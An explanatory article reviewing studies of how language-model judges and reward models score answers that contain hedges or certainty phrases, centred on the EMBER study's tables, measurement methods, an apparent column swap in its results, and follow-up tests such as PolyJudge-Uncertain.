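# How hedges and certainty phrases affect the scores given by language-model judges

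## What are epistemic markers, and how is a judge tested for sensitivity to them?

A model judge is a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, that grades texts or chooses between them. Most questions people ask chatbots have no single right wording for an answer, so a simple program cannot check the answer against a key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, model judges now also score benchmarks, classify content in live products and replace people in the training loops of new models.

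An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that expresses how sure the speaker is, such as "probably" or "I am certain". Developers have been training models to use these markers because they think an honest model should signal its doubts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER test set, raised the concern that judges might penalize models for signaling doubt. If they do, a model that admits doubt will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that bluffs, and training on those scores will discourage models from admitting doubt.

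### How model judges grade

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" In single grading, the judge reads one answer, "Canberra", and marks it correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, includes a typical prompt for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads "Canberra" and "Sydney" side by side and picks the better answer. Either format can include a reference answer, which is the known correct answer that the judge checks against.

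A reward model is another kind of judge. Developers train it on preference data (records of which of two responses people preferred), and it gives each response a single score, such as 2.1 for "Canberra" and −0.7 for "Sydney". Developers use these scores to train other models or to pick the best of several draft responses. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call reward models black boxes because it is often unclear which features of a response determine its score.

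The grading format affects what a test can show. A reference answer removes much of the guesswork from grading. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one. In pairwise comparison, many judges favour whichever text comes first, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders.

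Arguments rarely have an answer key, so a test of epistemic markers on arguments lacks the correct answer that a factual question provides. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 as opening speeches for their side, and could check the ratings only against those of human annotators. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), 12 models compared pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectic quality.

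### Hedges and certainty phrases

A hedge is a marker that expresses doubt, and a certainty phrase is one that expresses confidence. (The EMBER study calls them "weakeners" and "strengtheners".) The neutral version of a text has no marker added. One answer in all versions looks like this:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. |
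| Confident | I am certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra. |

With "Canberra" as the answer key, all of them are correct.

Studies differ in which markers they test. The EMBER study took the 20 hedges and 20 certainty phrases that earlier researchers had found most often in model outputs, and sampled them in proportion to their frequency. The most common hedges are "I'm not sure" and "I cannot say for certain", and the most common certainty phrases are "I am confident" and "I am certain". These are long, explicit, first-person statements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list built for moral reasoning, which has mostly single words, such as "might", "perhaps" and "seem" for hedging and "clearly" and "definitely" for certainty. That list also needs a rule for negation, because "not clearly" doesn't express confidence. A judge could easily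 react to "I cannot provide a definitive answer" but not to "probably", so a result for one list may not apply to the other.

An early study, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), inserted 50 markers into trivia questions for GPT-3 to answer. GPT-3 was right less often after certainty phrases than after hedges (40% against 47% on average). The model was answering questions in this study, whereas a judge grades answers that already contain the markers.

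### Changing the marker and nothing else

Lower marks for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, when both are collected from ordinary use, are weak evidence that the hedging itself affects a judge's scores. Writers may hedge more when they are wrong, and the judge may be responding to the mistakes. Reber and colleagues describe the same problem for sentiment. If the negative texts in a collection also have more typos, comparing averages mixes the effect of the typos with the effect of the tone.

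The way out is to compare each text with a counterpart that differs only in the feature of interest. For a reward model R, a question x, and the hedged and neutral versions of an answer to it, the effect of the hedge is the average of

R(x, hedged answer) − R(x, neutral answer)

over many questions. With a judge that gives verdicts, the researcher counts changed verdicts instead of subtracting scores. The content is the same on both sides, so any systematic change must come from the wording.

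All of this depends on the rewrite, which has to hold several things constant:

- The claim. "I think it's Canberra" still names Canberra, but "it could be Canberra or Sydney" names two cities and deserves a different grade. Some common markers come close to this line. The EMBER list includes "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", and either can withdraw a claim if it lands in the wrong place.
- Its correctness. The EMBER study had GPT-4o insert the markers, told it not to alter meaning or correctness, and then had people check the results. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, who built a test set named JudgeBiasBench, had a second model judge each rewritten pair again and threw out the pairs in which the better response no longer came out ahead. For their test of confident wording, 351 of 500 sampled pairs were left at the end.
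- Length. Judges can favour longer texts for their length alone. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, and GPT-3.5 fell for the padding in 91.3% of cases. A marker always adds words, so a comparison of hedged with neutral text cannot be perfectly matched. Hedged against confident text, with phrases of similar length, is a cleaner contrast.
- Naturalness. One model example in the EMBER instructions expands an acronym and then tacks on ", undoubtedly". A judge that marks this down may be reacting to clumsy English.

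Language models asked to change one feature of a text tend to change others too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting for another purpose. To address this, they have the model rewrite twice, first adding the feature and then removing it from the result, and they compare the two rewrites instead of using the original. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so the corrections should not affect the comparison. The method assumes that adding and removing the feature have the same side effects, and that these add to the score independently of the feature. For hedges this is only partly plausible, because adding a hedge lengthens a text and removing it shortens it.

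The studies also differ in what they compare. The EMBER study adds a marker to a fixed answer, or to one or both answers in a pair. Zhou, Huang and colleagues make the better of two responses less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Their test measures assertiveness preference, a judge's tendency to favour the more confidently worded of two texts. Because both responses change, the test cannot separate a penalty for doubt from a reward for confidence.

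### Counting the changes

Researchers use three main measures. Accuracy change is the judge's accuracy on the marked texts minus its accuracy on the neutral ones, in percentage points. The verdict switch rate is the share of all items on which adding a marker changes the verdict, in either direction. The bias sensitivity rate, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues defined for pairs, is the share of initially correct judgments that become wrong after the wording changes.

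In an invented example, a judge grades 100 correct answers and accepts 90 of them in neutral form. After a researcher adds hedges to the answers, the judge rejects 12 of those 90 and accepts 2 of the 10 it had rejected.

| | Accepts hedged version | Rejects hedged version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts neutral version | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Rejects neutral version | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

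Accuracy falls by 10 points, from 90% to 80%. The verdict switch rate is (12 + 2)/100, or 14%. If the items were pairs and 12 of the 90 initially correct choices became wrong, the bias sensitivity rate would be 12/90, or 13.3%.

Accuracy change subtracts the verdict switches in one direction from those in the other, while the verdict switch rate adds them. A judge can therefore change many verdicts with no change in accuracy. In the EMBER study, adding certainty phrases to correct answers left GPT-4-turbo's accuracy at 86.5%, although 3.8% of its verdicts switched, 1.9% in each direction. The switch rate alone is also insufficient because it doesn't show direction, so a judge that favors hedged answers could have the same rate as one that penalizes them.

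Effects can also cancel out when a test set mixes correct and wrong answers. Suppose the example also includes 100 wrong answers, of which the judge correctly rejects 80 in neutral form and 90 with hedges. The judge is harsher on hedged answers of both kinds, but its accuracy over the whole set is 170 out of 200 both times, because with hedges it accepts 10 fewer correct answers and rejects 10 more wrong ones. The EMBER study reports correct and incorrect answers separately for this reason.

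Judges are also noisy, changing some verdicts even when the input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature (the setting that controls random variation in a model's output) at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its pairwise verdicts, and rates across judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Jagged Judges* reports flip rates between 2% and 9% for nine recent frontier models under changes that carry no information, such as a random string in the prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* found that labels for arguments differed between runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases.

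Noise of this kind doesn't change average accuracy, but it inflates the verdict switch rate and the bias sensitivity rate because neither can fall below zero. GPT-4-turbo's 3.8%, split evenly between the two directions, could be entirely noise. To check, a tester can grade the neutral versions twice and measure how far the switch rate with markers exceeds the rate without them.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues use McNemar's significance test to check whether switches in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would produce. For 12 switches against 2, the statistic is (|12 − 2| − 1)²/(12 + 2), about 5.8, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.016. The drop in the example is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 90 initially correct judgments, the 95% interval around the bias sensitivity rate of 13.3% runs from about 8% to 22%.

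### Bias and lack of knowledge

A wrong verdict on a hedged answer may come from what Zhou, Huang and colleagues call judgment bias or from judgment error. An ideal judge would respond only to how well each response does the task, which they write as Q. Real judges may also respond to the surrounding context and to features unrelated to the task, such as tone or length, which they write as Z. A judge is biased if changing Z systematically shifts its verdicts while Q stays fixed. It makes an error if it misjudges Q because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. For example, a judge makes an error if it prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" to the right answer when both have the same tone. If it chooses correctly there but switches to the wrong answer when that answer begins with "undoubtedly", the wording has changed its verdict.

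This is why the bias sensitivity rate starts from correct judgments, but the filter is imperfect. A judge that picks at random from each pair would get about half of the original pairs right, then get about half of those wrong in the second round, so its bias sensitivity rate would be near 50% even though it has no bias. The study also counts switches in both directions, which would expose this judge because it would switch from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Ignorance and bias are harder to separate in less extreme cases. Wording seems most likely to change a verdict when the judge is unsure of the answer, so both may well occur on the same items.

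The distinction also assumes that certainty belongs to Z. That is reasonable for a short factual answer with an answer key, because "I'm not sure, but Canberra" still names the right city. It is much less clear for arguments. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a judge score reasoning from 1 to 5 with criteria based on Toulmin's model, which counts the qualifier, the part that limits how far or how firmly a claim holds, as part of the argument. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tells its judge to ignore writing style "beyond what each dimension itself requires", and one dimension is whether the premises give the conclusion enough support. Under either rubric, an argument may be better with "probably" in its conclusion if the evidence supports nothing stronger, so a judge that scores it differently from the unhedged version could be applying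 the rubric correctly.

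## How much do hedges and certainty phrases change a judge's verdict?

Judge models from 2023 and 2024 accepted GPT-4's correct answers less often with an added hedge. The drop ranged from 3 to 47 percentage points, depending on the judge. Adding certainty phrases lowered the acceptance rate by at most 5 points. Both figures come from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, an October 2024 preprint presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2025. It remains the main source on the size of the effect, but its test set, EMBER, contains only factual answers and short instructions, not arguments.

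### How the EMBER study worked

EMBER has two parts, one for each grading format. For single grading, the researchers took 2,000 answers from EVOUNA, a dataset of chatbot answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers respond to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and half to trivia questions from TriviaQA. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 answers, and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, wrote the other 1,000. The human graders marked 844 of GPT-4's answers and 847 of New Bing's as correct.

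Some of those labels look doubtful. In one of the study's examples, the question is who plays Drew's boyfriend on the television series *The Night Shift*. The answer key has "Rick", the character's name. The answer names both the character and the actor, Luke Macfarlane, but is still labelled incorrect. The same label applies to the neutral, hedged and confident versions of an answer, so errors like this probably distort the accuracy levels more than they distort the changes between versions.

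For pairwise comparison, the researchers took instructions from the MixInstruct benchmark and had GPT-4o write two outputs for each. One reworded a known correct output, and the other was plausible but contained a subtle error. For the instruction to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds, the correct output gives 5,000 and the incorrect one gives 500. The paper's text gives the number of instructions as 823, but its table of dataset statistics gives 832. The table's total of 7,488 is nine times 832, so 823 may be a mistake.

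After GPT-4o inserted the markers, the authors edited about 2% of the question-answering texts and 4% of the instruction outputs, mostly lists in which a marker had no natural place. Each of the 2,000 answers then had three versions.

The five judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 (Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B below). In single grading, each judge received the question, the reference answer and one output, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the output was correct. The prompt did not mention tone or certainty, and it forbade any explanation, so the main results describe verdicts given without written reasoning. In a side experiment, one judge reasoned first or received a warning about hedges and certainty phrases, with mixed results.

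### Single answers, graded against a key

For the 844 correct answers by GPT-4, each judge accepted the following shares:

| Judge | Neutral | With certainty phrase | With hedge | Change with hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | −47.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | −5.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | −3.2 |
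| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | −19.0 |

(The row for GPT-4-turbo corrects what looks like a printing error in the study, explained below.)

The judges had the answer key, so they only needed to check whether a hedged answer named the same thing. Llama-3-8B still rejected more than half of the correct hedged answers, and GPT-4o, the newest of the OpenAI judges, rejected about a quarter. The other three judges lost between 3 and 5 points.

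Random flips cannot explain these drops, because random flips would go in both directions about equally. Multiplying the reported percentages by 844 gives approximate counts. With hedges, GPT-4o rejected about 164 correct answers it had accepted without them, and accepted 3 it had rejected. For Llama-3-70B, the least affected judge, the counts are about 30 and 5. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 16.5 for Llama-3-70B's counts, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 tries.

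The evidence on certainty phrases is weaker. These phrases led GPT-3.5-turbo to reject about 51 answers it had accepted and to accept 11 it had rejected. The corresponding counts for Llama-3-8B are 42 and 1, so the penalty is clear for both models. For GPT-4o, the counts are 18 and 5, which probably reflects a real but small penalty. The differences for Llama-3-70B (7 and 3) and GPT-4-turbo (8 and 5) could easily be noise.

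The size of the hedging penalty also depends on whose answers the judge reads. The study's appendix breaks the results down by question set and by the chatbot that wrote the answers. These are the changes in acceptance, in points, when correct answers gain a hedge:

| Judge | GPT-4's answers, Natural Questions | GPT-4's answers, TriviaQA | Bing's answers, Natural Questions | Bing's answers, TriviaQA |
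|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −37.8 | −55.3 | −23.8 | −27.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | −3.6 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −4.8 | −5.6 | −1.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −16.0 | −21.8 | −7.5 | −5.8 |

All twenty changes are negative, but their size varies. Every judge penalized hedges less in Bing's answers than in GPT-4's, and for GPT-4o the penalty was less than half as large. The researchers sampled the hedges from the same list both times, so something about the answers themselves must affect the penalty. Bing's answers may be longer, which would make a single hedge less prominent, but the study didn't test this. A figure like "19 points for GPT-4o" comes from grading a particular kind of answer and may not carry over to others.

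At least for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, the hedging penalty does not seem to come from judges relying on wording when a question is difficult. GPT-4o had little trouble matching GPT-4's correct TriviaQA answers to the answer key, accepting 98.4% of them in neutral form, but it accepted only 76.7% with hedges. On Natural Questions, it accepted fewer neutral answers (86.0%), yet hedging lowered its acceptance rate by fewer points. Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern. These judges may be reading a hedged answer as a failure to answer. One of the most common hedges in EMBER is "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could treat as a refusal even if the right name follows.

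### Why hedges make judges look better on wrong answers

The judges rejected more of GPT-4's 156 incorrect answers when the answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B rejected 46.8% of them in neutral form and 87.2% with hedges. GPT-4o's rejection rate rose from 82.1% to 88.6%, and the other three judges' rates rose by between 2 and 8 percentage points.

The judges became more likely to mark any hedged answer "No", but no better at spotting mistakes. When the answers were hedged, GPT-4o rejected about 10 more of the 156 wrong answers and about 160 more of the 844 correct ones.

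Hedges lower the score that the answering model receives. Suppose a developer had used GPT-4o to grade GPT-4 on these 1,000 questions. By the human labels, GPT-4's true score is 84.4%. GPT-4o would have given it about 81% for its neutral answers and about 64% for the same answers with hedges. The score would have dropped from about 88% to about 42% with Llama-3-8B as the judge, but only from 79.5% to 76.5% with GPT-4-turbo.

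### The reported exception

The EMBER study reports that GPT-4-turbo, unlike the other judges, preferred answers with hedges or certainty phrases and often marked them correct. In the study's main table, hedges raise this judge's accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers from 86.5% to 88.5% and lower its accuracy on incorrect answers from 91.7% to 88.5%. If this were right, one judge in five would favor hedged answers.

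The appendix tables contradict it. They give GPT-4-turbo's accuracy separately for the two question sets, and the main table should be the average of the two, weighted by the number of answers. For correct answers, the appendix has 394 from Natural Questions and 450 from TriviaQA, so the averages are:

- neutral: (394 × 84.5 + 450 × 98.0) / 844 = 91.7%
- with hedges: (394 × 81.0 + 450 × 95.1) / 844 = 88.5%

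The main table lists these figures under *incorrect* answers. The same calculation for the 106 and 50 incorrect answers gives 86.5% in neutral form and 88.5% with hedges, which the table lists under *correct* answers. The columns for GPT-4-turbo therefore appear to be swapped. They also appear swapped for its grades of Bing's answers, where the averages match the opposite columns to within 0.1 points. The averages for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo on GPT-4's correct answers match the column for correct answers.

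The sample sizes show that the main table is wrong where it disagrees with the appendix. The main table gives GPT-4-turbo 91.4% on the 156 incorrect answers with certainty phrases, but that score is impossible, since judging 142 of them correctly gives 91.0% and judging 143 correctly gives 91.7%. Judging 771 of 844 answers correctly does give 91.4%.

This is an inference from the published numbers, and neither version of the preprint confirms it. The October 2024 version and the April 2025 revision contain the same figures and claim the same exception. The abstract in the conference proceedings mentions no exception and describes a negative bias toward markers in general. ndurner, a blogger who summarized the study, repeated the apparent error, a rise of 2.0 points, in a table of results.

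With the columns restored, GPT-4-turbo behaves like the other judges. It accepts fewer correct answers when they contain hedges (about 31 verdicts switched to "No" and 4 to "Yes") and rejects slightly more of GPT-4's incorrect ones. The earlier example, in which this judge's verdicts switched equally in both directions, would then describe the 156 incorrect answers, and the 1.9% that switched each way would be only three verdicts.

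### Choosing between two outputs

In the pairwise part of EMBER, each judge read an instruction and chose between a correct and an incorrect output, without a reference answer. Each output could be neutral, hedged or confident, which gave nine combinations per instruction. The judges saw each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the two results, so a judge that always picked the first output would score 50%.

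The prompt also banned ties, so the judge had to reply "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". One output in each pair was always wrong, so a tie would never have been the right verdict. But the ban forces a judge that can't tell which output is correct to pick one anyway, and even a slight bias against hedges can then determine its choice.

The table shows how often each judge chose the correct output:

| Correct output | Incorrect output | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
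|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hedged | 94.1% | 95.5% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Confident | Hedged | 89.4% | 93.5% | 88.4% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Neutral | Confident | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Confident | Confident | 78.6% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 77.0% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
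| Confident | Neutral | 67.4% | 83.3% | 70.4% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Confident | 52.2% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Neutral | 46.8% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

All five judges did worst when only the correct output had a hedge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. The bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of initially correct choices overturned by hedging the correct output, was about 40% for Llama-3-8B and about 6% for GPT-4o. When only the incorrect output had a hedge, all five judges did better than on neutral pairs, for the same reason that hedges helped them reject wrong answers in single grading.

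The judges preferred plain statements to confident ones, and confident ones to hedged ones. When researchers added a certainty phrase to the correct output alone, every judge chose it less often, by 2.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.6 for Llama-3-8B. When one output was confident and the other hedged, GPT-4o chose the correct output 94.8% of the time if it was the confident one and 90.3% if it was the hedged one.

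When both outputs had hedges, accuracy barely changed because both were penalized. Llama-3-8B still switched 22.1% of its choices, 12.0% toward the correct output and 10.1% away from it. The paper's interpretation is that markers influence judgments even without a consistent direction, but some of the switching may be noise, especially from a small judge that often can't tell the outputs apart.

### Does the hedge only break ties?

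A rough calculation shows how much of the pairwise effect could come from pairs in which the judge was guessing. Suppose a judge knows the correct output for a share *k* of the neutral pairs and guesses on the rest, getting half of the guesses right. Its neutral accuracy is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2,

so *k* is twice its accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o's accuracy of 93.3% implies that it knew the correct output in 86.6% of pairs and guessed in 13.4%. If a hedge on the correct output turned every guess into a wrong choice and left the rest alone, accuracy would fall to *k*, and no further.

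| Judge | Lowest accuracy if hedges only decide guesses | Actual accuracy with hedge on correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 88.3% |

For the three OpenAI judges, accuracy stays above the limit, so broken ties could account for the whole effect. For the two Llama judges, it falls below the limit, so hedges must have overturned some choices that the judge would otherwise have got right without guessing. The calculation gives the most that broken ties could explain, because it treats every neutral error as a failed guess. If some of those errors were not guesses, ties explain less of the effect.

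A judge that uses hedges only to break ties does little harm on subjects where it can identify the correct answer, and a judge with more knowledge would have fewer ties to break. This account fits single grading less well, because GPT-4o rejected hedged answers that it could easily match to the answer key.

### The two formats rank the judges differently

GPT-4o lost 19.0 points to hedging in single grading and 5.0 in pairwise comparison. The other OpenAI judges and Llama-3-70B lost more in pairwise comparison than in single grading. GPT-4-turbo lost 6.6 points in pairwise comparison and 3.2 in single grading, GPT-3.5-turbo lost 19.3 and 5.2, and Llama-3-70B lost 16.5 and 3.0. The study's conclusion that more capable judges are more robust fits the pairwise results, but in single grading GPT-4o lost more than GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

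These differences can't be credited to the format alone, because the two parts of EMBER also differ in their questions, in who wrote the outputs, and in whether the judge had an answer key. Two separate mechanisms plausibly explain the results. The key seems to protect Llama-3-70B in single grading, because the model can check the answer instead of relying on the tone. GPT-4o may apply a stricter standard when asked "Is output correct?" and reject a hedged answer that it would still prefer to a wrong one. For example, if the question asks for the first prime after 50, it may reject a hedged 53 on its own but still recognize that it is a better answer than an unhedged 51. Separating the two mechanisms would require running the same questions in both formats, with and without a key.

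### Reversing the ranking of two models

In practice, developers often use a judge to compare two models, and rarely to compare a correct output with a deliberately wrong one. On many prompts, both models give a correct output or both fail. The EMBER study tested this case by having Llama-3-70B judge outputs from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Without hedges or certainty phrases, the judge preferred GPT-4o's output in 58.6% of comparisons and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's in 41.4%. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's outputs, its share fell to 22.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo's rose to 77.2%.

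The 35.8-point swing is more than twice the 16.5 points the same judge lost when one output was correct and the other wrong. This is probably because the judge has little else to base its verdict on when both outputs are good or both are bad.

The test is an extreme case because one model hedged every output and the other hedged none. If GPT-4o hedged only a random share *h* of its outputs and the effect were proportional, it would win 58.6 − 35.8 × *h* percent of comparisons. Its win rate would fall below 50% once it hedged more than about 24% of its outputs. The drop could be smaller for a model that hedges sensibly, because it would hedge mostly on questions it gets wrong, where it might have lost anyway.

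The result also depends on the judge. In the pairwise test, Llama-3-70B lost about three times as many points to hedging as GPT-4o did. A ranking judged by GPT-4o would probably have shifted less and might not have reversed.

### Human graders

If people also marked hedged answers down, the judges could be imitating them. To check, the researchers took 100 items from the question-answering part and recruited nine proficient English speakers through a university's online community. Three graded the neutral versions, three the confident versions and three the hedged versions. All nine saw the answer key.

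The human graders agreed with the original labels 87.3% of the time on both neutral and confident answers, and 87.0% of the time on hedged ones. Three people each graded 100 items per version, so the difference is one verdict out of 300. The paper concludes that people judge answers by their correctness and ignore hedges and certainty phrases.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With 300 verdicts per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is around 5 points either way, even if every verdict counts as independent. Each version also had its own three graders, so lenient graders on the hedged version could have hidden a small penalty for hedges. Agreement between graders was lowest on the hedged answers (a kappa of 0.676, against 0.786 for neutral ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The hedges may have caused the extra disagreement, or those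 three graders may just have differed more in their standards.

The single accuracy figure also combines correct and incorrect answers, so opposite changes can partly cancel out. A fair comparison requires combining the model judges' results in the same way. On all 1,000 of GPT-4's answers, hedges cut accuracy by about 15 points for GPT-4o and by more than 30 for Llama-3-8B, but by only about 1 point for Llama-3-70B, about 2 for GPT-4-turbo and about 4 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The human test is therefore good evidence that people are less sensitive to hedges than GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B were, but it can't show that they are less sensitive than the other three judges.

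The answer key also limits the result. With the key, the graders only had to compare two short texts, so their own opinion of the answer hardly mattered. The researchers chose this setup because grading the instruction outputs would have depended on how much each person knew. But people who rate chatbot responses for training data often have no key, and without one they may well prefer confident answers.

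### Later tests

Later studies used their own materials. JudgeBiasBench rewords both responses in a pair, so it cannot confirm EMBER's figures for a hedge alone. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) reassess the hedging penalty across several languages.

Rerunning EMBER on newer judges would be easy because its code, prompts and data are public. The size of the public dataset is worth checking first, because ndurner reports that the released question-answering part has 1,000 entries, half the number given in the paper.

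## How much of the effect comes from the way the answers were reworded?

Datta and Baitalik built a test set, PolyJudge-Uncertain, to find out whether the hedging penalty also occurs outside English. In their pilot, they found a 35-point penalty for hedged answers, but it disappeared after they repaired the sentences that carried the hedges. In the full test, the judge accepted hedged and assertive answers equally often, but it still chose the assertive answer when it compared two correct ones side by side.

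EMBER could have a similar problem, because about a fifth of its hedges can withhold or deny the answer they are attached to. Its texts are in English, so bad translation can't be the cause.

### The pilot and the repair

PolyJudge-Uncertain has 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English). In each language, every question has a correct and an incorrect answer, each in an assertive and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. The wording comes from fixed templates. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, with a single base prompt.

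The pilot had 80 items from five questions. These are the correct answers that the judge accepted in single grading:

| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Full test | 1,278 of 1,280 (99.84%) | 1,279 of 1,280 (99.92%) |

The pilot had only 20 hedged answers, and because they were written from templates, they amount to even fewer independent ones. A clumsy template repeats its fault in every question, so one bad Hindi sentence could have spoiled five of the 20. The pilot's gap may therefore not be the same effect in new languages, even though it falls between the 19 points that GPT-4o lost in EMBER and the 47 that Llama-3-8B lost.

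Datta and Baitalik concluded that unnatural templates had produced the gap. They warn that translation, transliteration (writing one language in the script of another), punctuation and script conventions can accidentally change a sentence's meaning. They repaired the templates and added quality checks before the full test.

In the full test, this judge gave hedged answers at most a tiny penalty with these templates. It rejected one of 1,280 hedged answers, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate at about 0.4% if the answers are treated as independent. The judge made about ten errors across all 5,120 items, all from three questions. Excluding the 101 items that had not passed the quality checks didn't change its accuracy.

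Easy questions alone don't explain why the penalty vanished. In EMBER, GPT-4's correct TriviaQA answers were also easy for GPT-4o to judge, but it still rejected more than a fifth of them when they contained hedges.

The comparison with the pilot can't isolate the effect of the repair, because the number of questions also rose from five to 320, and the repaired hedges may be milder as well as more natural. Running the old templates on all 320 questions would show how much of the gap came from their wording.

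### Two correct answers side by side

In the pairwise part, the judge had the reference answer and could declare a tie. When both answers were correct and differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons. The assertive answer had won every such comparison in the pilot, so the repair hardly affected this preference.

The judge still put correctness ahead of assertiveness. When the hedged answer was correct and the assertive one was wrong, it chose the hedged answer 1,277 times and the assertive one twice, and declared one tie.

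Datta and Baitalik interpret this as a tie-breaker, in which the judge checks correctness first and picks the more confident answer if both are equally correct. These ties differ from those in the earlier calculation for EMBER, where the judge couldn't determine which output was right. GPT-4o-mini had the answer key and could verify that both answers were right, yet it almost never called a tie.

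A preference like this would matter a lot when developers compare two good models. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 80 of 100 questions, but only one hedges. This judge would give them nearly equal scores in single grading, but in pairwise comparison the hedging model would lose almost all of those 80 questions.

Datta and Baitalik also raise the possibility that the judge is rewarding an answer's similarity in form to the reference, not its confidence. The questions call for short factual answers, and an assertive answer may look more like the expected one. If the reference is "Canberra", then "The capital is Canberra" is closer to it than "I'm not sure, but the capital may be Canberra". They therefore limit their conclusion to pairwise grading of short factual answers with a reference, and don't claim a general bias against hedging.

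The comparisons between two wrong answers seem to favour the rival explanation, that the judge picks the answer closest to the reference. The judge declared a tie in 1,134 of those 1,280 cases, or 89%. If it always used confidence to choose between answers that were equally right or wrong, it should have picked a winner in these cases too. If it scored answers by how closely they matched the reference, two wrong answers would both fail, which would explain the ties. But the judge may also give no credit to any wrong answer and compare style only between correct ones, so this evidence isn't decisive.

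EMBER's pairwise results suggest that both the added words and the doubt they express affect judges' choices. The judges preferred plain statements to ones with a certainty phrase, which is hard to explain if they reward confidence as such. They also preferred certainty phrases to hedges, although both add words that a short answer doesn't need, so doubt itself seems to count against an answer. These comparisons had no reference answers, so the judges can't have been matching the form of a reference, but they may have been matching the form of a typical answer.

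A direct test would be to hedge the reference answer. If the reference reads "It is probably Canberra" and the judge still picks the assertive answer, similarity to the reference's wording can't be the reason.

### Did the rewriting change more than the hedge?

In EMBER, GPT-4o added the hedges and certainty phrases, while the neutral answers stayed as the chatbots had written them. Any other change GPT-4o made while adding them would therefore count as an effect of the hedge or certainty phrase.

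*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) has models rewrite claims in response to everyday requests, such as fixing the grammar or improving the flow, with an added instruction to preserve the meaning. It then measures how far the rewriting shifts a model's estimate of whether the claim is supported. The experiment is meant to show that even unintentional changes of style affect these estimates.

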